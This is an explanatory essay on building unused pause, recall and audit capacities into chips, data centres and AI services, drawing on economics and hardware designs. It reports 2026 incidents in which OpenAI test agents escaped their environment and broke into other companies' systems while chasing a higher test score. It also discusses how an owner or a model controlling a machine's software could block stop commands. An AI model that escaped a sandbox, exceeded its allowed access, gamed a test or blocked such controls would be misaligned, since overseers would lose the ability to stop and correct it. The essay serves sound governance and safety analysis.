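# Building unused intervention options into AI infrastructure: keeping the ability to pause, recall or audit

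## What it means to build in an intervention and leave it unused

A latent option is a capacity to intervene in an AI system. Somebody builds and discloses it in advance, but it restricts nothing until a person with authority uses it. The intervention may be a pause, a recall or an audit. A pause reversibly stops or slows computation, as when a company suspends the training of a model. A recall withdraws a released model from its users or replaces it with an earlier version. An audit checks afterwards, from records or the hardware itself, what somebody trained, ran or changed. The question is whether the builders of chips, data centres and AI services should build these capacities now, when nobody has decided to use them and perhaps nobody ever will.

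Much of the thinking behind the idea comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe unless governments halt its development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) gave the name Off Switch to the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let a legitimate authority stop dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, for decades if necessary. They want a halt, but because most of the world does not agree with them, their main request is only that humanity "preserve the option to Halt". Malo Bourgon of MIRI made the same distinction before a Canadian parliamentary committee, explaining that building an off-switch does not mean shutting down all AI development, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

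The ability to stop AI is more open to dispute than Barnett and Scher suggest when they say it "should be uncontroversial" that humanity ought to have it, because whoever can halt everyone's computing holds a great deal of power. Their own comparison of strategies rates the Off Switch and the halt that follows it as a middling risk for authoritarian lock-in, though a low one for loss of control, misuse and war. But people can support having the ability to stop AI without supporting a halt. Someone who finds talk of extinction overblown may still want a way to turn off a model that has started breaking into other people's computers.

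In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026). Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, two members of Congress introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026; Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The draft is dated 13 July, so work on it had begun before the public heard of the break-in. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). By November, a state report was recommending emergency shutdown authority, and *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of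 California, 2026) linked the recommendation to "dozens" of incidents in which models had escaped from testing.

### The layers of the AI stack

An AI service rests on several layers of equipment and companies. The bottom layer is chips, specialised processors that do the arithmetic for training a model and for inference (running the trained model to produce outputs). A data centre houses thousands of chips and supplies power, cooling and the fast network links that let them work on one job. A cloud host rents out this capacity or runs models on it for customers. The model developer trains the model and often keeps its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, private. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. At the top, a deploying company builds the model into a product, such as a coding assistant, and gives it the passwords and tools it needs. One firm can occupy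 several layers, and Google occupies all five.

Pausing, recalling and auditing mean something different at each of them.

| Layer | Pause | Recall | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The chip slows down or refuses new work | Possible only for a model that runs on particular chips and no others | The chip signs a statement of which software it is running |
| Data centre | The operator cuts the power or throttles the links between chips | The operator erases the copies of the weights on site | Inspectors count the chips and compare power use with the declared work |
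| Cloud host | The host suspends a customer's job or account | The host stops offering the model | The host's records show who rented how much computing, and when |
| Model developer | The developer halts a training run, or stops or slows inference | The developer ends access or returns users to an earlier version | Saved weights, training records and usage data show what changed |
| Deploying company | The company halts one session or one agent | The company switches its product to an older model or a backup | Logs show what the agent did, and with which passwords |

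The rows for the chip and the data centre draw largely on *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), which catalogues measures that governments might need for a coordinated halt. These include kill switches on chips and limits on the links between them. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data constantly, so slow links can stop a big training run while smaller jobs carry on. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines the options in the developer's row fairly concretely. A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off a single account and shut down the whole system. The government would also have to consider gentler steps, including throttling and moving dependent operations to an earlier version. After an emergency order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its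 operating data), which an auditor could use. The bill covers companies that run large models and offer them to others, and puts no duty on chip makers.

At the top of the stack, products are already on sale. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. It lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's entire account, by blocking the credentials that the agent needs.

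A switch low in the stack, such as one that cuts power to a hall of chips, affects every model that depends on the equipment. It stops the dangerous job, but also the hospital scheduling software running on the next rack. A switch high in the stack is more precise but easier to get around. If a company halts its own agent, for example, the same model keeps running for every other customer. Perez considers it a central difficulty of AI agents that different parties control different pieces, so stopping an activity at one point may leave it running at another.

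The interventions also depend on one another. Authorities must know where the chips are before they can inspect them or shut them down, as Barnett and colleagues point out, so a pause at the chip layer requires a kind of audit. Recall has almost no meaning at that layer. It would need models that run only on specified hardware, a technique to which Barnett and colleagues gave their lowest grade for technological readiness in mid-2025.

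### Four conditions

A capacity counts as a latent option if it meets four conditions:

- *Existence*: it is already there, physically or in software.
- *Disclosure*: the people who own and use the equipment know that it is there and what it can do.
- *Idleness*: it restricts nothing as long as nobody uses it.
- *Readiness*: people can use it faster than anyone could build it from scratch.

The red stop button beside an escalator, Perez's simplest example, meets all four, but meeting the definition doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. In February 2026, riders at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, passed a man caught at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the button. Perez concludes that stopping is an institution as much as a device. He asks what people can interrupt, who may do it, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts.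 A latent option provides the means to interrupt but doesn't settle the other three questions.

A built-in intervention is idle if the owner can run the same work, at the same speed and for the same customers, as without it. A shutdown circuit can meet this condition even though it takes up space on a chip, somebody has to pay for it, and the people who hold its keys need guarding.

Readiness is relative, so a switch that takes a week to operate counts as ready if the alternative is three years of engineering. According to MIRI's *Summary* of its research agenda, much of the infrastructure behind an Off Switch could realistically take years to build. Barnett and Scher list it as an open question which components need long preparation and which could be built at short notice. The grades in the catalogue by Barnett and colleagues offer a rough answer, at least for mid-2025. They gave data-centre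 restrictions the highest grade, meaning that there was no technological hurdle. Restrictions built into the chip got the lowest, which they reserve for measures without even a working prototype. Building early therefore saves the most time at the chip layer, because a government that wanted a switch during a crisis would probably have to wait for somebody to design and manufacture it.

Tracking chip shipments does not fit this pattern. The technique got the highest grade, and suppliers could begin at once with ordinary sales records. Yet Barnett and colleagues want tracking to begin soon because delay makes it harder. Presumably this is because somebody will later have to find every untracked chip.

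### Controls, plans, powers and backdoors

An active control fails the idleness condition because it changes what people can do today. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used classifiers, programs that sort incoming requests, to divert questions touching on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. The classifiers limited users from the first day. If Anthropic had installed the same classifiers but left them switched off, and had said publicly that it could turn them on, they would have been a latent option.

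An intervention is built in only when the means to carry it out exist, so a written plan is not enough. Barnett and colleagues describe a scenario, the "Last-minute Wake-up", in which world leaders act only after AI has done substantial harm, first dealing with the emergency and then imposing worldwide monitoring of computing. Anyone could write a plan for this today, but most of the halt plans they reviewed depend on measures at a low level of readiness, so the leaders might find that nobody has made the equipment the plan requires. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (2025) likewise treats technical containment, hardware tracing and regulatory authority as parts of one structure, and holds that credible points of control already exist for some of it.

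A legal power to intervene can also exist without the technical means to carry it out. On 12 June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models. The company had no way to sort its users by nationality, Perez writes, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including a great many people whom the order did not concern. Access returned in stages that ended on 1 July. Anthropic had the latent option of withdrawing a model altogether, but not the more selective one that the order called for.

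Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm, which two language models had coded independently, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. The missing capacity was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, but mostly technical for physical harms and for AI agents. The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because language models did the coding, but the split matters because new technical controls help only where the lack of such controls was the problem.

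A backdoor and a latent option may have identical hardware, and only disclosure distinguishes them. A buyer who knows about a shutdown circuit can test it, ask who holds the keys, negotiate over them or buy from someone else. A buyer who does not know about it cannot check that it is idle, so secrecy also undermines the idleness condition. The builder can keep the keys secret but must disclose everything the mechanism can do. A documented shutdown channel that can also copy a customer's data without the customer's knowledge is a backdoor for copying, even though it is a latent option for shutting down.

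### Hard cases

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that stop working without an operating licence, a signed permission that expires. Suppose the manufacturer announces this openly and renews every licence automatically. The mechanism exists, everyone knows about it, and the manufacturer can stop a chip by declining to renew its licence. But the mechanism fails the idleness condition, because the chip runs only as long as somebody keeps granting permission. The owner may notice nothing for years, but if the issuer goes bankrupt or the connection fails, the chip stops without anyone having decided that it should. A chip that runs by default and halts only on receiving a signed stop order meets the condition, even if most of the circuitry is the same.

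A chip that only reports its location meets all four conditions, but only as an option to audit, since it cannot pause anything. It counts as idle even though it transmits constantly, because the condition concerns restriction and a location report restricts nobody. If a government bans the chip from certain countries and uses the reports to enforce the ban, the reporting becomes part of an active control, even though the hardware is unchanged.

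A log that nobody reads is, perhaps surprisingly, one of the options that most clearly pass. If a developer records its training runs, tells people that it does so and never opens the file, the record restricts nothing. It also does better on readiness than any switch, because nobody can go back and record last year's training run. The preservation duty in the AI Kill Switch Act takes effect upon an order, so it can save only what the company was already recording. A log can still fail on existence, for example if the company deletes its records after thirty days and the question comes up after ninety.

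Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer recall the model. The developer can close its own service and cloud hosts can drop the model, but people who have downloaded the weights keep their copies, and Barnett and colleagues call preventing their use "very challenging". Some ability to pause remains for uses that need a large data centre, but not for a model small enough to run on a home computer, because monitoring consumer machines is another measure to which Barnett and colleagues gave their lowest grade. Barnett and Scher ask what level of proliferation would make an Off Switch infeasible altogether. Recall stays possible only if the weights stay private, and a rule to keep them private restricts developers from the day it comes into force, so nobody can preserve the option to recall without an active control.

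## What an unused option is worth

Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, and economists have studied irreversible choices since the 1970s. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the choice between preserving and developing a wild area. Development destroys the area for good, while preservation leaves the choice open until people know more about what the area is worth. Arrow and Fisher showed that even a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk should count the loss of that later choice as a cost of developing now. They called this cost quasi-option value. In the same year Claude Henry found that planners who treat the average outcome as certain will take irreversible steps too often.

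Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought the idea to business investment in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). One of their examples is a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will settle permanently at either $300 or $100, with equal chances, and the interest rate is 10 per cent. If the company builds now, it can expect revenue worth $2,200 in today's money, so its expected profit is $600. If it waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, it has equal chances of making about $1,545 or nothing, so its expected profit is about $773. Being able to decide later is therefore worth about $173 to the company. The usual rule of investing whenever expected revenue exceeds cost leaves out this amount.

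Waiting is valuable here because the company learns the price in time to act on it and cannot recover its $1,600 once it has built the factory. If the company could resell it at full price, it would lose nothing by building immediately.

David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why new technologies make this kind of waiting difficult. A young technology is easy to change, but people do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this dilemma, and advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. A latent option follows this advice because engineers build it while the technology is still easy to change, and somebody else decides whether to use it once the technology's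 effects are clear.

### A garage and a bridge

Engineers use the same reasoning when they design structures for needs that may never arise. They call a feature a real option if it gives the owner the right, but not the obligation, to do something later. *Real Options by Spreadsheet* (de Neufville, Scholtes and Wang, 2006) uses the example of a multi-storey car park, loosely based on one at Bluewater, a shopping centre in England. Each level holds 200 cars. Forecast demand is 750 spaces on opening day and another 750 within ten years. An occupied space earns $10,000 a year, and every space, occupied or not, costs $2,000 a year to run.

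If the demand forecast were exactly right, the best garage would have six levels and a net present value (all future income minus all costs, in today's money) of $6.24 million. De Neufville and colleagues simulated 2,000 possible futures in which demand could be up to 50 per cent above or below the forecast. Across these futures, the six-level garage was worth only $2.87 million on average. High and low demand don't cancel out, because a full garage earns nothing from extra drivers, while a half-empty one loses money.

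The next design was a garage of four levels with footings and columns strong enough to carry more. The stronger structure adds 5 per cent to the initial construction cost, or about $0.7 million. The owner adds a level whenever demand has exceeded capacity for two years running. After the cost of the stronger structure, this design was worth $5.12 million on average, $2.25 million more than the six-level garage. It also cut the worst loss from $24.68 million to $12.62 million.

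Part of the gain came from building less at the start, which cut the initial investment from $22.74 million to $14.48 million. An AI switch doesn't save money this way, because a company that installs one still needs all its chips. The switch is closer to insurance, and de Neufville and colleagues warn that insurance against losses is often not enough to make a project attractive.

The bridge over the Tagus in Lisbon was built with an option that went unused for almost thirty-three years. It opened in 1966 for road traffic only, but the designers used high-strength alloy steel in the trusses so that engineers could later add a lower deck with two railway tracks "with minimum effort", according to New Steel Construction's *Bridge over the River Tagus*, an account from the time of construction. The Portuguese government had to spend considerably more at the outset, according to de Neufville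 and colleagues. A photograph in CVCE's *António Guterres at the official opening of the rail link* shows the prime minister crossing by train on 29 July 1999.

Preparation made the railway much easier to add to the Tagus River Bridge, but it was still a large construction job. Engineers had to reinforce the structure and add a second set of main cables, according to B2's *Tagus River Bridge 1966*. The original designers had expected to need extra cables, but they had not planned for the road to grow from four lanes to six.

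At the 12 per cent discount rate of the garage study, a benefit thirty-three years away must be about 42 times the option's extra cost to justify it, or about 3.6 times at 4 per cent. Discounting matters less for AI, since most people who want a switch think that somebody may need it within a few years.

### The argument for AI

Applied to AI, the argument for building a latent option has six premises:

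1. People may one day need to pause, recall or audit AI systems.
2. Adding the means at that point would take too long.
3. Adding them now is cheap.
4. The means will work when somebody uses them.
5. Nobody will misuse them.
6. They restrict nothing in the meantime.

Barnett and Scher rely on most of these when they say that the ability to stop AI should be uncontroversial. They add that the same tools would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls the same project "building the brakes". He considers the case for it quite strong in an idealised world, but he is much less sure which versions are worth having in the real one, because he worries that international restraint would concentrate power.

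Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply similar reasoning to governments. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but spend freely on the ability to regulate later. They oppose both a moratorium on building data centres and a treaty banning the most advanced AI development, whereas Barnett and Scher want a worldwide halt. Both pairs still favour preparation, although they don't all want to prepare the same things. Their agreement is some evidence that whether to build an option is a separate question from whether to use it.

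Whether a switch works, and whether anyone misuses it, depends heavily on the mechanism and who controls it. The need, the delay and the cost are easier to judge in general.

### Need

Some people who build the most advanced models think they may have to slow down. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that society would benefit from an "option to slow or temporarily pause" development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 of them signed it, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development.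 In the full text, which the newsletter writer Zvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they refer to an "option to buy time" and do not ask anyone to slow down now.

The signatories know more than outsiders about what is coming, but they are a small minority of the employees at their companies. A count that Zvi quotes puts them at 9.8 per cent of employees at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind, though the share is higher among senior people. The count doesn't show whether the other employees disagreed or never got round to signing.

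The July break-in is stronger evidence because something went wrong. OpenAI's agents also got into at least one other company, Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So at least one developer has already needed a pause. But OpenAI paused without special chips or a new law, which suggests that a single company can stop its own training when it wants to.

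Companies lack a way to slow everybody at once. The signatories write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Carlsmith thinks the situation may be less bleak than the prisoner's dilemma many people take it for, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In his example with two countries, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if a country builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. If the rival races, the country does better by racing too. If the rival goes slowly, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so the country probably does better by going slowly as well. Each side would then hold back if it were confident that the other was doing the same. Working methods for monitoring and stopping AI training could provide that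 confidence, if they exist before the race becomes too intense for anyone to agree on them.

The option to pause is also worth having only if a pause could do more good than harm. Carlsmith weighs the benefits that a delay would postpone. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent. He reckons that even if safe superintelligence would end both, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks this is quite easy to achieve for at least a few years, but perhaps not for decades. Nick Bostrom, whose work Carlsmith discusses, counts only the interests of people alive today and concludes that a slowdown of a few years is about the most that would benefit them. Both calculations allow for a pause of limited length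 but give much less support to a halt lasting decades, which Barnett and Scher want the Off Switch to make possible.

### Delay

Winter and Bullock expect preparation to take years, because governments have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write legal powers that are flexible enough to be useful. If governments start only when the danger is unmistakable, the time for a proportionate response will probably have passed. Warnings may also come late, because institutions are bad at recognising exponential growth. Winter and Bullock give the example of the International Energy Agency, which predicted for more than a decade that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing at roughly 25 per cent a year.

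Emergencies, however, shorten lead times. Carlsmith points to the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and deployed hundreds of thousands of planes and tanks. He also expects that AI systems could help develop monitoring technology. A crisis effort on that scale would greatly speed up hiring inspectors, passing laws and writing software. It would help less with hardware, because nobody can add a circuit to a chip that has already left the factory. The premise about delay is therefore strongest for chips, and for records, which can't be created after the event.

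Building a switch early is also risky, for the same reason as building Dixit and Pindyck's factory early. The builder cannot fully recover the investment, and next year will know more about what kind of AI needs stopping. Winter and Bullock mention the Audio Home Recording Act, a 1992 American law on home taping, which the spread of the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress had passed it. A chip switch designed around the way companies train models in 2026 could also become obsolete quickly. According to option theory, it is therefore better to build the parts that are slow to add and useful in many different futures, like the columns in the garage, and leave the rest until somebody knows what to build.

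### Cost

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should hardly worry about wasting money. The stakes are so high, they write, that a measure with only a 5 per cent chance of some benefit would justify its cost a thousand times over. Taken alone, this argument would justify almost any proposal with a small chance of helping, including proposals that compete for the same few experts. Winter and Bullock exclude measures that would hold back innovation or backfire, so applying their argument depends on identifying those measures.

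Most of what they recommend is clearly cheap. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to email the government once every few months. Audits would cost the companies somewhat more. But their argument concerns government capacity and does not transfer easily to hardware. Manufacturers and their customers would pay for a shutdown circuit, and an attacker who got hold of the keys could use it. At the garage's 5 per cent premium, a $10 billion data centre would cost an extra $500 million.

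The mechanism also has running costs, because somebody has to test it, guard the keys and train the people who would use it. Barnett and Scher add that false alarms could be costly, and they leave open how many a good system should tolerate. Reports and logs can fairly be called cheap, but the cost of a chip mechanism depends on its design, and choosing a design that is cheap because it is easy to bypass would save nothing.

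### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that people will need to intervene. Building in an option to do so costs 10 units, and the option works 70 per cent of the time. When it works, it avoids 1,000 units of loss, whereas improvising avoids 400. There is also a 1 per cent chance that somebody misuses the option, causing a loss of 200 units.

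On average, the built-in option avoids 700 units of loss when people need it, which is 300 more than improvisation. A 5 per cent chance of gaining 300 is worth 15. Building costs 10, and the risk of misuse costs another 2, so the net value is +3. As a formula:

net value = *p* × (*r* × *L* − *I*) − *C* − *m* × *H*

Here *p* is the chance that the option will be needed, *r* is its reliability, *L* is the loss it avoids if it works, and *I* is the loss that improvising would avoid. *C* is the cost of building the option, *m* is the chance that it will be misused, and *H* is the harm that misuse would do.

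The margin is thin. The table shows how far each number can move, with the others unchanged, before the option is worth nothing.

| Quantity | Assumed | Net value is zero at |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people need to intervene | 5% | 4% |
| Loss avoided by improvisation | 400 | 460 |
| Cost of building | 10 | 13 |
| Reliability | 70% | 64% |
| Chance of misuse | 1% | 2.5% |
| Cost of any restriction while the option is unused | 0 | 3 |

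In the most likely future, nobody needs to intervene and the builder loses the 10 units. Someone who plans only for that future will never build the option. Henry described this mistake, which led to the six-level garage.

The example also assumes that people avoid none of the loss when the switch fails. If they can improvise and avoid 400 units of it, the net value at 70 per cent reliability rises from +3 to +9, and it stays positive until reliability falls to 40 per cent. The net value therefore depends heavily on whether people maintain their other ways of stopping AI or let them decay because they trust the switch.

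Higher stakes weaken the objection about money but not the one about power. Someone who believes that AI threatens human survival might multiply the losses by a hundred. The harm from misuse should probably go up by the same factor, because misuse of a worldwide off switch could also be catastrophic. The net value is then +1,290, and the building cost of 10 is trivial, much as Winter and Bullock argue. But the option is still worth nothing if the chance of misuse reaches about 7.5 per cent.

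### How an option expires

The option to add trains to the Lisbon bridge stayed useful for thirty-three years because a train in 1999 needed much the same kind of deck as a train in 1966. AI is changing faster than railways did. Most proposals for a pause rely on the fact that training a dangerous model takes many specialised chips, which are hard to hide. This advantage shrinks every year as researchers find ways to get the same performance from less computing.

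Carlsmith uses an estimate from 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. Suppose that the leading developer pauses, and a rogue group outside the pause has a tenth of its computing power. The group needs its methods to become ten times more efficient, which takes a little over three halvings, or slightly more than two years. With a hundredth of the computing power, it needs about four and a half years. In general:

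time to catch up = halving time × log₂(1 ÷ the group's share of computing power)

With a tenth of the leader's computing power, the group catches up in about 1.4 years if the halving time is 5 months, the low end of the range, and in 3.9 years if it is 14 months, the high end. Progress might slow during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. It could also speed up through automated AI research, which has become more likely since 2024. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years, but that secret algorithmic research may well defeat a pause lasting decades.

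An unused option also loses value over time. Suppose dangerous training takes 100,000 chips today, and governments put switches only in data centres with more than 10,000. If the number of chips needed halves every 8 months, a data centre small enough to have no switches could do the same training in a little over two years. Governments would have to keep extending the switches to smaller sites. Barnett and Scher expect the same problem with monitoring, and add that other countries could eventually make their own advanced chips, beyond the reach of controls on today's few suppliers. A switch built into new chips also becomes useful only once those chips make up enough of the total, which depends on how fast they replace old ones.

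Legal thresholds go out of date in the same way. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, then one of the best reasoning models. Winter and Bullock point out that the final training run for its underlying model apparently cost less than $6 million. They would let a regulatory agency set such definitions, since an agency can revise them faster than a legislature can pass a new law. Nobody can revise a circuit as they would a definition, although a manufacturer may be able to update the software that controls it.

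Expiry can eliminate the small surplus in the worked example. Suppose the 5 per cent chance of need is spread evenly over ten years, and the switch becomes useless after eight. The chance that somebody needs the switch while it still works is then 4 per cent, which reduces its net value to zero.

An option can also become unusable while its mechanism still works. If hospitals, banks and power companies come to depend on a model, stopping it could do more damage than letting it run. This is Collingridge's dilemma again: by the time people discover what is wrong with the technology, it has become too useful to interrupt. Keeping an older model or a manual procedure ready for those customers would make the option usable for longer, and the cost of that backup should be counted as part of the option's cost.

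## Pausing compute: switches in chips and data centres

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) proposed the operating licence in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) as part of a larger design, which would give every high-performance data-centre chip a hardened security module. The module would block the chip unless its firmware (the built-in software that runs the hardware) was up to date and, where the rules required one, its operating licence was valid. CNAS thought leading firms could make such a module secure in 18 months to four years. It added that the features "need not be used immediately" once governments had mandated them, which is close to the definition of a latent option.

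Many of the parts were already on sale. Apple uses on-chip checks to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google uses them to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But manufacturers don't usually design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. Also in 2024, the research organisation RAND published two designs that Ansari (2026) reviews in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. In one, a chip drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. The other limits which chips can exchange data at high speed.

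### Stop commands

A stop command relies on a public key that the manufacturer wires into the chip and a matching private key that an authority keeps. The authority signs an order to stop, and the data centre's network carries it to a small controller on the chip. The controller checks the signature against the public key and, if it is genuine, slows or halts the chip's work. A second signed order starts the chip again. Each order needs a number that can be used only once, so that an owner can't undo a later stop by replaying an old restart order. The mechanism stays idle and the chip runs at full speed until a stop order arrives.

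Halting a whole chip also halts any harmless work on it. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested a gentler response that restricts the chip's fast internal memory. They simulated an Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, running parts of well-known language models. Cutting the capacity of one shared memory to an eighth reduced the speed at which a model reads its prompt by up to 80 per cent, but hardly affected the speed at which it writes its answer. Making the same memory eight times slower to respond cut writing speed by 80 per cent and left reading speed almost unchanged. An authority that wanted to slow both reading and writing would therefore need both restrictions.

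The extra circuitry is tiny, fewer than about 10,000 one-bit storage elements, and the simulated chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, a small fraction of a second. No one has yet put these throttles into a real chip, and the tests covered inference, not training. An 80 per cent cut in speed makes a job take five times as long but doesn't stop it, so a dangerous agent would keep working. The slowdown gives people time to investigate, and it disrupts everyone else less than a full shutdown would if the suspicion turns out to be wrong.

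The weak point of any stop command is getting it to the chip. The owner controls what information reaches the chip, so an owner who doesn't want to stop can block the command. For this reason, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call an expiring licence "the only reliable way" to build a remote off switch. Their argument assumes an unwilling owner, but a company whose own agents have escaped its control, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, wants the command to get through. Ma and Forzani consider this case, in which the model may control the software on the machine but cannot alter the circuits. They leave open how the command would reach those circuits without passing through software that the model controls.

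### Operating licences

An operating licence avoids the problem of delivery because the chip stops when no message comes. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives the most detailed design. It scatters thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, and each one goes through the same cycle:

1. The block generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it out through the owner's network.
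2. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce, so nobody can use it twice.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit.
4. If the signature is genuine, the block adds a fixed number of operations to its allowance.
5. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block halts the piece of circuitry it controls.

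Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as routing data, and an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. A block uses about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. Licensing is a greater burden. In one of Petrie's illustrations, a million chips have a thousand blocks each and every block needs a new licence twice a day, which requires two billion licences a day.

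The length of the licence determines how fast a pause takes effect. Suppose every chip holds a 30-day licence and the expiry dates are spread evenly. If the issuer stops renewing, half the chips stop after 15 days and all of them after 30. The share of chips that have stopped is the time since renewals stopped divided by the length of the licence. One-day licences would stop everything within a day, but so would a one-day failure of the server that issues them, because a chip stops when no new licence arrives, whether the issuer refused it or the server failed.

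| Length of licence | Half the chips stop after a refusal | All the chips stop | Share stopped by a one-day server failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 100% |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 14% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 3% |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 1% |

Renewing licences early improves the trade-off between surviving server failures and pausing quickly. If owners renew two-day licences every day, each chip always has at least a day left on its licence, so a server failure of less than a day doesn't stop any chips. Refusing to renew the licences would still stop every chip within two days. However, a full pause always takes at least as long as the longest server failure the schedule is designed to survive. Petrie suggests licences that last days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

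Days are also a poor measure of how much computing a chip can do before it stops. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which proposes a worldwide "Compute Pause Button", mentions two thresholds common in regulatory proposals: 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster of chips. A cluster running at that speed would finish such a run in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. With 30-day licences, chips have 15 days left on average when the issuer refuses to renew, which is enough for the cluster to finish about a dozen more runs. Under the Compute Pause Button, each licence would therefore allow a quota of operations, and owners would have to ask for more when it ran out. This works even for chips with no internet connection. But an owner can split a large job among many chips that each stay within their quota, so the issuer has to add up the quotas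 across the whole cluster.

A licence is always in use. In Petrie's design, the allowance starts at zero each time the chip is switched on, so the owner needs permission even to restart a machine after a power cut. A stop command is fail-open, meaning that the chip keeps running if the signal is lost, whereas a licence is fail-closed, meaning that the chip stops if no new licence arrives. If the authority behind a stop command loses its private key, it can no longer stop the chip, and the owner notices nothing. If every copy of a licence issuer's key disappeared, the chips would stop for good, so Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places.

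Petrie and colleagues suggest reducing the harm of losing a licence by setting a baseline of uses that remain permitted without one. These could include work on clusters too small to be dangerous, or inference on models that authorities have already approved. A hospital could then keep using its scheduling software after its licence lapsed, as long as the model had been approved beforehand. The baseline limits the issuer's power only if the issuer cannot change it, but then nobody can reliably correct mistakes in the baseline.

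A manufacturer could install the licence check and leave it switched off as a latent option. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licensing in roughly this way, as something governments and developers may adopt later if the risks warrant it. But someone would have to send the chip a message to turn the check on, and an unwilling owner could block that message as easily as a stop command. A remote switch that works against an unwilling owner therefore has to rely on permission that expires, so it cannot be left unused until needed. Physical access is the exception, because officials who can reach a building can cut its electricity whatever its owner wants.

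### Location verification

Location verification can narrow down where officials should look. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own private key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Real connections are slower and take detours, so the chip is usually much closer.

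Petrie and colleagues write that the result is normally precise only to the level of a country, and that the chip could add a delay to make it even less precise. Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million over several years. It is much cheaper than any other mechanism here, and a chip that only reports its location remains idle. But a long delay or a missing reply proves little, because the chip may have gone to a forbidden country or may be switched off in a warehouse, so somebody has to go and look.

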